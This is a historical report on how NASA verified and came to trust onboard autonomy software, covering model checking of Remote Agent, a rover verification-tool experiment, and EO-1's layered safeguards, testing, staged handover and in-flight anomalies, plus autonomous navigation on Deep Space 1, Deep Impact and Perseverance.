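The group heard about the failure on Tuesday 18 May and offered to help. On Friday the Remote Agent team gave them the executive's source code without identifying the fault and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group decided to finish over the weekend without contacting the people who had already debugged it. As a hint, they knew that the failure involved a handshake between a planner process and an executive process.

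One half of the group read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. The other half received these lines, without being told which part looked wrong, and wrote a small model in Java. Java PathFinder, a tool the group had built after the laborious translation of 1997, converted the model for SPIN. By Sunday morning the search had found the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

Members of both halves of the team recognised the pattern from 1997 when they saw it in the code, so they knew what to model. The model checker then showed that the suspected order of events could happen. The engineers therefore relied heavily on reading, but they read the source code rather than the plan.

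The weekend model also shows how a simplification can go wrong. The real event counter grows without limit, which would give the checker infinitely many states, so the group reset the model's counter to zero after every third event. They had no proof that this was safe. In such a model, if a task misses exactly three events, the counter returns to its earlier value and the task behaves as if there had been none. The group later built a tool that replaced the counter with true-or-false statements, such as "the task's copy of the counter equals the current value", and used an automatic logic checker to ensure that the simplified program still allowed everything the original could do.

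The result came too late to affect the flight. Remote Agent made its last run on the same Friday that the group received the code, and the project had already rejected the repair. A model of the repaired loop could have quickly provided evidence for the repair, but Havelund and colleagues do not mention anyone asking for one.

### Four teams and a rover

A single error found after the fact is weak evidence that model checking beats testing in general. *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software* (Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues) describes a controlled comparison on the executive of K9, a research rover at Ames. The executive carries out plans whose actions have conditions, such as "start within ten seconds of the end of the previous drive". Its core was about 9,600 lines of C++, which the experimenters translated into about 7,300 lines of Java.

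Four NASA computer scientists and four graduate students on summer internships worked in teams of two. One team tested the program in the ordinary way. Another used static analysis, which examines the source code without running it. A third used runtime analysis, which records a single run and checks whether the same steps in a different order could have caused an error. The last used Java PathFinder, by then a model checker that worked directly on Java programs. After three days of training, each team had sixteen working hours on each of three successive versions of the executive.

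The experimenters put back real bugs that the K9 developers had fixed. Ten of these counted in the end. The table gives results for the three teams that worked on the same Java code.

| Seeded bug | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Found early | Found early | Found early |
| Subtler deadlock, only in version 2 | Missed | Found early | Found early |
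| Most complex deadlock, only in version 3 | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Data race (two threads using a variable at once without protection), in all versions | Missed | Found in each version | Found in version 3 |
| Errors in carrying out plans | Missed two that malformed plans would have exposed | Found the most | Found few at first |

The testing team expected timing errors, so they ran the program on two operating systems and two versions of Java, changed thread priorities and inserted pauses. They found two deadlocks that the experimenters had not known about, but fewer of the seeded timing errors than the other two teams. This result is consistent with what Remote Agent's programmers had said in 1997.

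The deadlock that only model checking found involved threads waiting for signals, as did the deadlock in flight. The runtime tool's deadlock check looks for threads that take locks in conflicting orders, so it cannot detect this kind of deadlock. Its separate check for data races might have flagged Remote Agent's unprotected counter.

Model checking did worse on bugs that nobody had planted. The teams reported 18 of these: three deadlocks and 15 errors in carrying out plans. The model checking team found only two, and another team also found each of those. Brat and colleagues left these bugs out of their comparison because they could not tell how many were the same bug showing up in different ways. But most of the unplanned bugs concerned whether the rover did what its plan specified, which matters a great deal to an operator.

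The model checking team also lost time to mistakes in the material they had received. The experimenters had supplied a generator that was supposed to produce every possible plan up to a certain size, but it left some out, so the team missed a plan error until they corrected the generator during the last version. Some of the markings for steps that the checker could treat as indivisible were also wrong, and hid errors. Either mistake could have let a faulty program pass the check.

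The team's first model of time allowed so many impossible timings that they spent hours deciding whether a reported error was real. They replaced it with a stricter model that might miss errors but wasted less of their time. They said their main difficulty was having to understand the code in detail to tell real errors from false ones.

The static analysis team worked on a C version with different bugs, so the experimenters could not include it in the comparison. A long run of the tool took eight hours, and one took 23. It produced so many warnings that the team overlooked some obvious errors. Sorting through the warnings also made the team read the code closely, and they found four real errors that the tool could not have detected.

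With two people per method, the experiment could not separate the effects of the methods from those of the people using them, and Brat and colleagues say their results do not generalise. The experimenters also included developers of Java PathFinder and of the main runtime tool. The testing team skipped unit testing for lack of time. The direction of the result on timing errors is still believable because it matches the 1997 study and the flight. Brat and colleagues mention, as an anecdote, that the experiment prompted a rewrite of the executive. It also led the group to build a test system that uses the model checker to generate plans and monitors to check that the executive carries out each one correctly.

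### Checking the domain models

An executive runs a plan, but the plan's content depends on the planner's reasoning engine and domain model. Pecheur proposed that the engine's designers verify it once, using software that helps an expert construct a mathematical proof, and that the people who write each new domain model run it through a model checker.

A domain model suits model checking because it is already an abstract description. Engineers can translate it for a model checker without first simplifying it by hand, the step at which the SPIN study could have lost errors. Writing models as explicit statements therefore helps even if no one reads them, provided the statements are precise enough for a program to translate.

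Researchers at Ames tried model checking on a small planner model for an autonomous robot, which they translated by hand for three checkers. They found several flaws that testing had missed. The fastest checker, SMV, took 0.05 seconds, and the other two took about thirty. But none of the three could represent durations, so the researchers left out all timing. Such a check could not have found the bug in Deep Space 1's planner that depended on three durations.

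The work on Livingstone, Remote Agent's diagnosis program, got closer to practical use. Ames and Carnegie Mellon University built an automatic translator from Livingstone's models to SMV. Engineers at Kennedy Space Center used it on a model of a plant that would make rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere, and they could write properties in Livingstone's own notation. One standard check was that exactly one rule applied for a component's next step, whatever mode it was in. If two applied, the model required the component to be in two modes at once. Other checks tested whether the plant could reach normal operation and recover from failures.

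SMV processed the plant's model, which had about 10^50 states, in less than a minute. It represents whole sets of states as logical formulas instead of visiting states one by one. Every state in this model was also within three steps of the start, so SMV needed few rounds of calculation.

Pecheur notes that such a check has limits, because the diagnosis program may miss a fault if the plant has too few sensors, even when the model represents the plant accurately. To cover such cases, engineers would have to check the engine and the model together, which was beyond what model checkers could handle. Pecheur proposed a compromise, not yet built, in which a checker would run the real engine through many variations of a few mission scenarios.

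Planners may also keep some of their rules outside the domain model. *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) describes MrSPOCK, which drafts three-month plans for the European Space Agency's Mars Express orbiter. The orbiter needs a maintenance period every two to five orbits. A separate part of the program, written for the mission, enforces this rule, which the domain model does not contain. Checking the domain model alone would therefore not cover the rule, and Cesta and colleagues verify the finished plans as well as the model. The mission's science and operations teams then refine the drafts.

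Cesta and colleagues also write that researchers validated Remote Agent's own planner and diagnosis models by model checking, but Pecheur calls the planner work preliminary and describes only the robot model. Cesta and colleagues support their claim with papers from 2001, two years after the flight.

### A plan language with exact rules

A readable plan may still be ambiguous. Suppose two activities set the same variable at the same moment, one to "on" and the other to "off". If the language has no rule for this case, two executives could run the same plan differently, and a reader couldn't know which outcome to expect.

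NASA's Plan Execution Interchange Language, PLEXIL, was an attempt to remove this kind of doubt. A PLEXIL plan consists of nodes, each with conditions for when to start, stop, repeat or fail. Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu (2007) gave the language a formal semantics, a set of mathematical rules that fix how a plan moves from one state to the next. Researchers can use these rules to try to prove that the language is deterministic, meaning that the same plan with the same outside events always runs the same way, and compositional, meaning that people can work out a plan's behaviour from the behaviour of its parts.

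According to slides by Whalen (2014), the researchers wrote the rules both for PVS, a theorem prover, and for Maude, which can execute them and derive a model checker from them. They studied determinism and termination, among other properties. A proof of determinism would settle the doubt about the two activities for every PLEXIL plan. But the proof would apply only to the definition of the language, so it would not rule out bugs in the program that implements it, and a plan with an unambiguous meaning may still be a bad plan. The model checker derived from Maude can check individual plans, but Whalen mentions its use only on small ones.

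Brat's *Software Verification for Space Applications* describes how NASA planned in 2005 to combine these methods on a system made up of the EUROPA II planner and a PLEXIL executive. Engineers would use static analysis and testing to find programming errors in the planner, and model checking to find contradictions and gaps in the domain model. They would use all three methods on the executive. NASA cancelled the project at the end of that year, and work on PLEXIL continued in a smaller programme from 2006.

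Deep Space 1's testers had chosen many of their test values by intuition, and part of the later programme addressed this weakness. Engineers would write the flight rules in formal logic, and a program would generate goals for the planner so that the tests covered every part of every rule. The coverage criterion extended one that the US aviation regulator requires for flight software. Brat presents this as work in progress, along with the checking of procedures for human crews. NASA's *Formal Semantics of PLEXIL* page lists publications up to 2012.

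### Whether anyone approved a flight because of it

Havelund and colleagues write that verifying software like Remote Agent is critical to its acceptance by the managers of science missions, but they don't name a manager who asked for formal verification. They describe the formal work on Remote Agent as a feasibility study and say that Remote Agent's official qualification relied on conventional testing. Because Remote Agent was an experiment, it did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software.

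The dates are consistent with this. The SPIN study began in April 1997, after the project had reduced Remote Agent to a six-day experiment. It finished two years before the flight, on code that the programmers later extended. The second analysis came after the last run. Neither the K9 comparison nor the early PLEXIL work was tied to a flight decision. For the Livingstone models, the users were the engineers who wrote them, and they wanted to find their own mistakes.

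Verification arguably helped indirectly. The programmers corrected the errors SPIN had found, four of them serious, before the executive went through the tests that the project's managers knew about. Those corrections must have made the tests go better, even if no manager ever heard of SPIN. Formal logic also played a part in the approval, because the planner's testers used requirements written in it to check every test plan, though this proved nothing about the planner itself.

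The people who developed these methods mostly wrote about confidence as something still to come. Pecheur expected verification to become the key to using autonomous systems, and Cesta and colleagues wrote that it "may potentially" increase users' trust. The Remote Agent team lost most of a day of flight time to a deadlock caused by an error that a model checker could find, and in their report they called the incident "a strong impetus for research" on formal verification.

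## How Earth Observing One moved from experiment to routine autonomy, 2003–2017

Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 for parts of a single week. Earth Observing One (EO-1), a NASA satellite that photographed the Earth's surface, also received on-board planning software as an experiment, but its operators adopted it as their normal way of flying the satellite. They handed over control in stages over about twenty months, which makes their reasons easier to trace.

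NASA launched EO-1 in November 2000. *Earth Observing 1 (EO-1) Decommission Overview* (Mandl, 2017) describes it as a one-year mission to test technology for later satellites. It entered an extended mission in January 2002. By 2004 it had made over 5,000 observations against a target of 1,000 (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005, *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*). Nobody wanted to lose a mission that had cost more than $100 million, but EO-1 had already done what NASA built it to do, whereas Deep Space 1 still had an asteroid to reach when Remote Agent flew.

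JPL developed the new software, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE), working with NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which managed the mission. In a typical case, operators sent up a list of targets that included the volcano Etna. ASE's planner scheduled a picture, and an onboard program checked it for fresh lava. If the program found some, the planner fitted in another picture on a later pass; otherwise, the satellite didn't have to transmit the picture.

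### Three layers of software

The planner, CASPER, worked on a scale of tens of minutes. The executive, Spacecraft Command Language (SCL), expanded each planned activity into commands and reacted within seconds. Below them, EO-1's existing flight software controlled the hardware, reacted within a second and included its own fault protection. It received commands from SCL in the same form as commands from the ground, so it treated both alike.

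CASPER started with a plan that might break some constraints, picked one conflict, changed the plan to remove it, and repeated this until no conflicts remained. If two overlapping observations together needed more power than the satellite could supply, CASPER could move or delete one, but then had to check whether the change had caused a new conflict. It kept repairing its plan as conditions on board changed, whereas Remote Agent worked out a complete plan in one batch.

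The satellite's computers were slow and short of memory. A detailed plan for a week of operations, with about 100 observations and 50 ground contacts, would have taken up 224 megabytes, and CASPER had 32. It therefore kept an outline of the week and worked out the details only about six hours ahead.

Operators could see little of this detailed plan. CASPER sent a status packet of at most 248 bytes, which recorded the last conflict it had worked on and the change it had made. The designers considered adding each activity's start time and state but didn't have space. They also left out the options CASPER had rejected. Operators saw current data during ground contacts and recorded data about a day later. If something went wrong, they could download fuller log files, and engineers could replay the planner's decisions on a testbed if they could recreate its starting conditions. These records helped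 people understand a plan afterwards but, as on Deep Space 1, nobody could read it in detail before it ran.

People did see the goals in advance. Every day they sent the spacecraft a file of the next day's observations and ground contacts, which they had settled in a weekly scheduling process.

Each layer could block the one above it. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, by Cichy, Chien and colleagues, explains that SCL checked activities from CASPER before sending the corresponding commands, and that the flight software rejected dangerous commands from any source. All of ASE's commands passed through a small program called the bridge, and operators could order it to block them or to shut ASE down. The bridge did the job that the RAX Manager had done on Deep Space 1. Letting a trusted mechanism override an untrusted controller is now often called runtime assurance.

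### One hazard, four safeguards

EO-1's two main cameras could overheat, so Hyperion could stay on for at most 19 minutes and the Advanced Land Imager for at most 60. The team built a safeguard against overheating into each layer and added another to the operating procedures.

| Where | Safeguard against an instrument left on too long |
|---|---|
| Operations | For every turn-on command, find the turn-off command that follows and confirm that the gap is within the limit |
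| CASPER | The activity of using the instrument always expands into a turn-on and a turn-off within the limit |
| SCL | A rule tracks how long the instrument has been on and switches it off if the limit passes |
| Flight software | Fault protection shuts the instrument down |

Suppose CASPER schedules Hyperion to turn on at 10:00 and off at 10:10, and the turn-off command fails. A rule in SCL that times the instrument sends another turn-off command at 10:19. If SCL has crashed by then, the instrument keeps warming until fault protection responds. Fault protection needed no information about the plan. It monitored Hyperion's temperature and shut the instrument down above a maximum, according to *Safe Agents in Space* by Tran, Chien and colleagues.

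The safeguards were less independent than the table suggests. The team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's domain model, which ensured that the two layers agreed but also allowed a mistake in the model to appear in both. Cichy and colleagues print an example for calibrating Hyperion. According to their comment above the CASPER rule, the instrument's cover must be open, but the rule requires it to be closed, and the SCL check generated from it has the same mismatch. This may only be a slip in preparing the paper, but if the rule was wrong, SCL would not have caught the error.

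SCL also skipped some checks. It was meant to test conditions before each command, confirm that the command had arrived, and look for its effects a little later. But it received data about the spacecraft at varying rates, and some commands could not wait for it. The team left out several checks for these commands, according to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, so SCL issued them much as an ordinary stored sequence would. Fault protection still covered them, but the designers knew that it was not foolproof either and did not want to depend on it.

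### Building and reviewing the domain models

CASPER and SCL each had a domain model of EO-1. CASPER's model described activities, resources and how they would change over time, while SCL's model described commands and the satellite's current state in finer detail. Most of the development work for ASE went into these models, because the programs that used them were already mature.

The team began with the mission's own documents. It learned from reports on past observations which activities a picture required, such as calibrating the instruments before and after it. It took the limits, including the 19- and 60-minute ones, from the formal operating procedures. Operators provided spreadsheets of timing rules, many of them relative to when a ground station acquired or lost the satellite's signal. The team also reviewed the list of conditions that triggered fault protection, reasoning that acceptable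 operations should never meet any of them.

They then gave CASPER requests for pictures that EO-1 had already taken and compared its commands with those the ground team had sent. If two commands were in a different order, the model might be missing a constraint. The team could also feed the satellite's recorded responses into a ground copy of ASE to check the timing of each change. They corrected the model and repeated the comparison until no differences remained. Operations staff from several specialties reviewed the results.

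Spacecraft engineers and operators with about three years' experience flying EO-1 also reviewed the models together in tabletop sessions to find wrong numbers and assumptions.

In a separate safety review, specialists in each subsystem, such as power, guidance and the data recorder, studied a description of ASE and the commands it could issue. They listed the ways ASE might harm the satellite and proposed safeguards in the operating procedures and in each layer of software. Tran and colleagues report that the team implemented every safeguard it could build with reasonable effort and scheduled each one for testing.

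EO-1 provides the strongest evidence in the early missions that readability helped people accept autonomy. On Deep Space 1, spacecraft engineers had received the planner's requirements as a short English document and otherwise reviewed execution traces. On EO-1, people who had flown the satellite for years examined the planner's own model. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues write in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that models were often more readable than code and expressed their authors' intent directly, so they were easier to validate and more of the team understood the system. Dan Mandl of Goddard, the mission's director, is a co-author, so the judgement does not come from the software's developers alone.

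Readability mattered less in the other parts of the review. Comparing CASPER's commands with those the ground team had sent would work for any program that produces commands, including one trained on examples. The safety specialists needed to know which commands ASE could issue and what each would do to the hardware, which they could work out without reading the model. Only the tabletop reviews could provide a direct check of assumptions that past observations might never have tested.

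The model was also small, which made it easier to review. CASPER had so little computing power that the team modeled only a handful of resources, to limit the number of repairs.

### How much the tests covered

Each full test case represented seven days of operations and had 38 parameters. Twenty-two described the satellite's initial state, such as whether an instrument's cover was closed, and 16 described the scenario, such as the number of observations or the start of an eclipse. If each parameter could take only two values, one normal and one faulty, there would be 2^38 combinations, or about 2.7 × 10^11. At two hours per test, a single machine would need more than sixty million years to run them all. Cichy and colleagues count 36 parameters and 68 billion combinations.

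The testers followed Remote Agent's example and varied conditions around a baseline, the sequence of events they expected in normal use. They gave each parameter five values, ranging from a minimum to a maximum with the normal value in the middle. Changing one parameter at a time required about 150 cases. Testing every pair of values separately would have required 17,575 cases (703 pairs of parameters times 25 combinations of values). JPL planned to cover all the pairs in fewer than 100 cases with the all-pairs method that Remote Agent's testers had used.

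Other tests used random values, mostly close to normal, or changed conditions while the software was running. The simulator could change any parameter at any time to imitate a fault or an event that the model didn't include.

Cichy and colleagues report that the automatic test system ran more than six years of simulated operations in the first six months. That is equivalent to about 313 seven-day cases, or roughly one in 880 million of the two-valued combinations. The number of separate runs may have been higher, because Chien and colleagues write that a single test could cover from a few hours to a week. If every test had covered one day, there would have been about 2,200 of them, still only one in 125 million of the combinations.

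The ratio understates how thorough the testing was, since most combinations would exercise the same parts of the software in the same way. But it does show that trust in ASE didn't come from seeing it handle every case. The testers first had to judge which cases mattered, using the model reviews and three years of operations.

The team also set a minimum period that each version had to run without a failure before it could fly. The period was shorter on more realistic machines, which, as on Deep Space 1, could not run faster than real time. To show how demanding these periods were, the last column below gives the calculated chance that a program would pass if it failed at random, on average once every four months.

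| Platform | Required operation without failure | Chance that the faulty program passes |
|---|---|---|
| Linux and Solaris workstations | 1 simulated year | 5% |
| Single-board computers with the flight operating system | 1 month | 78% |
| Flight testbeds with EO-1's type of processor | 1 week | 94% |

The year on workstations was a demanding test of the domain models, but workstations could not reproduce the flight computer's timing. Errors that depended on timing would therefore appear only on the other two platforms, where the required test periods were too short to expose any but frequent failures.

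### The safety monitor

The testers had little time, so they concentrated on safety. They would tolerate a missed picture but not harm to the satellite. The workstation simulator checked timing, states and resources against CASPER's own model, so it could not reveal a mistake in that model.

To cover this gap, the team wrote a separate safety monitor that checked only for violations of safety and operating constraints. They built it without using the CASPER or SCL models. It checked the final commands ASE issued, not the plan behind them. For each constraint, it tracked the relevant state, such as whether an instrument was on and for how long, and reported any command that broke a limit. The team treated every violation as a high-priority defect.

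The monitor ran on the ground as a testing tool and, like the log checks on Remote Agent, could check commands from any source. It could not find a hazard that the reviewers had overlooked, because its constraints came from the same safety and model reviews. On the flight testbeds, the team also used a simulator of the whole satellite, written by other people, that covered subsystems missing from the CASPER and SCL models.

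### Handing over control in stages

| Date | What ran on the satellite | What people settled beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Cloud detection in images | All commands |
| May 2003 | SCL, sending commands by the new route | All commands |
| July–August 2003 | Plans that CASPER had generated on the ground | The whole plan |
| October 2003 | CASPER planning a calibration and a downlink | The goals |
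| January 2004 | CASPER planning images and downlinks | The goals |
| March–May 2004 | Image analysis that selected the next target | The goals and the possible targets |
| September 2004 | ASE running for 100 hours | The goals and the possible targets |
| November 2004 | ASE as the primary operations system | The goals and the possible targets |

In summer 2003, EO-1's operators flew four plans made on the ground before they let CASPER plan on board. These flights let operators read a plan in advance and test the executive and the new command route without relying on the planner. They correspond to the twelve-hour trial that Deep Space 1 dropped for lack of time.

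CASPER had little freedom in the early tests. Its input file already listed the steps of an observation, from turning the satellite to clearing the recorder. About a week before each test, the ASE team and the mission team agreed on a scenario and ran it several times on the flight testbed. They checked that the plan had no conflicts and matched the goals, and that the commands were on time and in a safe order. After each test, they compared the flight logs with those from the ground and investigated every difference. They then reset the processor, which restarted with its original software.

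A signed agreement defined success as five downlinks, five images, five decisions to keep or discard data, and five changes of target. ASE met the last of these criteria on 14 May 2004. In the tests that involved discarding data, the software only reported whether it would have deleted the image, and a dummy activity replaced the deletion.

ASE's scope remained narrow when it became the primary system. CASPER could command the satellite only in periods that operators had cleared. People on the ground calculated when EO-1 would pass over each target and uploaded the times as a table. They also still maintained the orbit and managed the momentum of the reaction wheels, which turn the satellite. EO-1 had three wheels instead of the usual four, which made momentum management too complicated for the model. ASE initially had no fault protection of its own. In autumn 2004 the team added Livingstone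 2, a successor to Remote Agent's diagnosis program. It could detect faults but not respond to them.

ASE's choice of targets was also limited, because operators had to upload the follow-up observation before the on-board analysis ran. The software only decided whether to take it. The team wanted ASE to revisit a site on the next five passes after an eruption, but the pass times could not be predicted precisely enough. Predictions made two weeks ahead could be off by a couple of seconds, and an image took about eight seconds.

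This narrow role allowed the team to use a learned component. Scientists had written the first program for telling snow, water, ice and land apart in images. The team later trained support vector machines, a machine-learning method, on images that scientists had labelled. Chien and colleagues report in their paper on lessons learned that these did better than the scientists' program and had replaced it in operations. A wrong classification could lead to a missed or wasted image but could not endanger the satellite, because any resulting request still had to go through CASPER, SCL and the flight software.

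### What persuaded the operators

JPL attributes the satellite's safety to disciplined development with extensive testing and phased deployment, redundant checks in the three layers, and a separate processor. It does not list readability, although the development process included reviews that relied on it.

EO-1 had two processors of the same type, one for the satellite's commands and data and one for its data recorder. ASE ran on the recorder's processor, so a crash there would not directly stop the main computer. This separation protected the satellite more than its science observations, because every image had to go through the recorder.

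ASE's developers also wanted a track record. JPL writes that they went far beyond the required twenty tests mainly because no future project manager would consider the software unless it had proved itself in flight. By spring 2005 the software had run for as long as three weeks without a break, and by August it had made over 3,000 autonomous data acquisitions beyond those tests.

JPL concedes that ASE had not gone through all the tests normal for operational flight software, because nobody had originally intended it to run the satellite around the clock. In 2004 the team still expected the flights to end in 2005. JPL argues that the software matured enough through operation and later testing. Flight experience therefore replaced some of the tests that would otherwise have been required. The change was possible partly because ordinary errors had turned out to have mild consequences.

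The team also tested less as confidence grew. Broad simulation campaigns for later versions took months and found little, so the testers concentrated on whatever had changed. A new version took three weeks to upload and days to check out, and the team uploaded only four in about eighteen months. When a fault appeared in flight, they could usually work around it on the ground, patch the software or wait for the next version. Changing a domain model was much easier, because the team only had to upload a new file and restart ASE.

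### What went wrong in flight

JPL counts about 25 anomalies in the 22 months to July 2005, four of which caused images to be lost. Anomalies were more frequent after new software versions. Many were minor, and none that JPL describes damaged the satellite. Although each version was supposed to run for a simulated year on workstations without a failure, something went wrong in flight about once a month.

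Errors in the domain models were the most common cause. In July 2004, SCL blocked a scheduled downlink because its model required the transmitter's voltage to be at the right level before the transmitter came on, but the voltage reading meant nothing until then. The rule was short and readable, yet reviewers missed the error. Tests missed it too, because the testbed had no transmitter and its simulated voltage was always at the "on" level. Operators started the downlink by hand, and the team deleted the rule. SCL also did not erase the images from the recorder, because its model correctly required a successful downlink first to protect the data.

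The layered checks had their clearest success in June 2005. The safety review had also identified the hazard that the satellite might turn with its instrument covers open and expose the instruments to the Sun. When CASPER tried to separate two overlapping observations, it kept a command to open the covers but not the one to close them. It then deleted later observations because they conflicted with the open covers, but kept a command to turn the satellite back towards the Earth. Before allowing the turn, SCL checked the covers, found them open and closed them.

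In August 2004 a check failed to catch an error. SCL had a rule against stopping the recorder while the instruments were still collecting data. The two commands came so close together that SCL's record of the instruments was out of date, and it let the recorder stop a couple of seconds early. The team changed CASPER's model to leave a longer gap.

The most serious error that JPL describes came in February 2005. CASPER tried to resolve an overlap between two observations, left the satellite in a state it could not correct, and then deleted all later observations because they conflicted with that state. No safety check applied, because failing to take images did not endanger the satellite. Operators noticed when expected images did not arrive. They stopped ASE, replayed its telemetry, found the cause and sent up a patch. EO-1 lost eleven images.

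Operators could also cause problems for the software. In January 2005 they turned the transmitter on by hand for an unscheduled contact. The next planned contact began by switching the transmitter on, but CASPER's model did not allow this when it was already on, so CASPER removed the contact from the plan. Operators then switched the transmitter off, but CASPER did not restore the contact because its start time was too close. The team removed the transmitter constraint after deciding that this posed no risk. Earlier, a mismatch between two upload procedures had given CASPER a file of random values instead of goals. CASPER discarded the file and went back to its existing plan.

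Separating the processors did not contain every fault. In November 2003, during ASE's first attempt to take a picture, the new software blocked a routine memory-checking task for too long, and the recorder's processor reset itself. Fault protection on the main computer then switched the recorder off, which erased the logs. The team could not reproduce the problem on the testbed and found the cause by reading the code. They changed the flight software so that the task no longer counted as critical. In April 2004 an ordinary command from the ground led to another reset, because ASE's traffic had overflowed a buffer designed for far fewer commands. ASE was unavailable for several days.

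After these failures, the teams corrected the model or the code, or changed a ground procedure. JPL does not report that they permanently removed any activity from ASE's control or demanded better explanations of its plans. They needed telemetry detailed enough to reconstruct an error, and the ability to stop the software while they did so.

### Costs and the years to 2017

EO-1's operators also had a financial reason to adopt ASE. NASA says that taking a picture had previously taken flight engineers 67 steps. According to JPL, operating costs fell from $3.6 million in the 2005 financial year to $1.6 million in 2006, and Mandl estimated that ASE accounted for about half of the saving, or $1 million a year.

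JPL's claim that ASE increased the scientific return more than a hundredfold is weaker. It rests on cases in which the satellite collected about 97,000 megabytes and sent down 837. That ratio measures the reduction in transmitted data, and it would be a gain in science only if the data the satellite didn't send had been worthless.

According to a 2019 NASA poster, ASPEN, a planner related to CASPER, drew up the mission's schedules on the ground, while CASPER and SCL revised and carried them out on board. People therefore still had a schedule to inspect, but the satellite could depart from it. NASA announced that it would switch EO-1 off on 30 March 2017. By then, according to Via Satellite's *Orbital ATK Concludes 17 Years of EO 1 Mission Support* (2017), the satellite had provided more than 92,000 images, including those from before ASE.

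EO-1 survived for more than twelve years after ASE became its primary system, which is evidence that the arrangement as a whole was safe. It is weaker evidence that CASPER itself was reliable, because JPL's list of anomalies ends in 2005, and the lower layers and the operators could correct its mistakes.

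## Navigation and rover driving with no plan to read in advance, from 1999

EO-1's operators could not read CASPER's detailed plans because the satellite had no room to transmit them. On some other spacecraft, nobody could have read the software's choices beforehand, because those choices depended on pictures the spacecraft had not yet taken. Examples are a probe correcting its course towards a comet and a rover crossing ground that its last photographs did not show. Operators can set the goal, the limits and the times at which such software may act, but they can't inspect the engine burn or the path in advance.

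### Steering by asteroids and comets

AutoNav, another new program on Deep Space 1, used the asteroid photographs that Remote Agent scheduled. The conference paper *Navigation for the new millennium* lists AutoNav's tasks as working out the orbit from pictures of distant asteroids, keeping the spacecraft on course with its ion engine and conventional thrusters, and updating the target's position during a close flyby.

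Asteroids are much closer than the stars behind them, so an asteroid's apparent position against the stars depends on where the spacecraft is. Rayman (1998) explained this principle in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* when he reported AutoNav's first major test in November 1998. Sighting one asteroid places the spacecraft somewhere on a line, and sighting a second in a different direction fixes a point. A single pair of pictures gives only a rough position, because an error of two arcseconds in the direction of an asteroid 100 million kilometres away moves the line by about 1,000 kilometres.

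*Orbit Determination Performance Evaluation of the Deep Space 1 Autonomous Navigation System* (Bhaskaran, Desai and colleagues, 1998) describes how AutoNav passed its observations through a filter. The filter uses the laws of motion to project the last estimate of position and speed forward, compares this prediction with the next camera measurement, and moves the estimate part of the way towards that measurement.

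The laws of motion make this kind of autonomy easier to trust. Between pictures, gravity and a gentle thrust of known size are almost the only forces on the probe, so its path can't bend abruptly. Engineers can simulate many flights with random measuring errors and see how far the estimates stray. Bhaskaran and colleagues assessed the accuracy of AutoNav's orbit estimates before the program had flown. The project also had an independent measurement, since radio tracking from Earth doesn't depend on the spacecraft's camera. Riedel, Bhaskaran and colleagues credit a radio navigation team in their validation report, *Autonomous Optical Navigation (AutoNav)*.

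Physics was less help in recognising a target. Moomaw (2000), in *The Technology of Deep Space*, reports that AutoNav could not lock onto the asteroid Braille during the flyby of July 1999. The laws of motion predict where an asteroid should appear in a picture, but whether software can find it there depends on its brightness and on the camera. Comets are also harder to predict, because escaping gas pushes them off the path that gravity alone would give. People on the ground still did much of the navigating for the later flyby of comet Borrelly. Bhaskaran, Riedel and colleagues (2002), in *Navigation of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft at Borrelly*, report that combining pictures, radio tracking and interferometry brought the error below 10 kilometres.

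NASA's Deep Impact mission left the last stage of its approach to comet Tempel 1 to AutoNav. In July 2005 the spacecraft released a probe, the impactor, into the comet's path. Bhaskaran, reviewing AutoNav's use on later spacecraft, explains that onboard navigation removes the signal delay, cuts the time between measurement and correction to minutes or even seconds, and can use data that arrive late.

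A stored sequence on the impactor fixed when AutoNav could act. The camera took a navigation picture every 15 seconds, and the sequence allowed three course corrections. AutoNav calculated the direction and size of each burn, and the attitude control system carried it out. The operators could read the timetable in advance, but not the direction or size of the burns. According to Space.com's report *Bullseye*, the first burn came about 90 minutes before impact and lasted 21.5 seconds, and the second came about 35 minutes before impact. The impactor would have missed the comet with no burns or with only the first.

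Engineers could calculate in advance how far an error would carry the probe off target. A leftover sideways speed of 0.1 metres per second causes a miss of 540 metres if it is present 90 minutes before impact, and 210 metres if it is present 35 minutes before. The mission planned for a targeting error of no more than 700 metres, so the later burns could correct mistakes in the earlier ones.

The deputy project manager told Space.com that confidence "went sky high" when the first burn worked, because the team had checked everything else after releasing the impactor. He said this after the mission had succeeded, and the burn came too late to influence the decision to release the impactor. A wrong burn would have ruined the mission's main experiment, but it was unlikely to lose NASA a spacecraft it wanted to keep, since the impactor was meant to be destroyed.

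### How Perseverance picks its path

Operators normally send a Mars rover commands once per sol, or Martian day. If they specify every turn, they can safely send it only as far as existing pictures let them judge the ground. The rovers' hazard-avoiding software, which engineers also call AutoNav although it is a different program, lets them send it further.

NASA's Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, has the most developed version of this kind of driving. Operators choose waypoints, and AutoNav finds a route between them, as Popular Science's *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover sets distance record* explains. (In December 2025, generative AI produced the waypoints for two of the rover's drives, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*.) AutoNav builds a height map from pairs of pictures and looks up to 15 metres ahead. It then sorts candidate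 paths by preference, and a separate algorithm, ACE, tests whether the highest-ranked ones are safe, according to *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020). Poor sorting slows the rover, but ACE still has to check a path of any rank before the rover takes it.

Operators set limits on the search. They specify a maximum tilt, a minimum clearance under the rover's belly and a maximum slip, which is the share of wheel motion that produces no forward movement. They also draw keep-out zones on the rover's map. According to NASA, AutoNav is good at detecting large rocks and steep slopes but does not detect sand, so people have to mark sandy areas.

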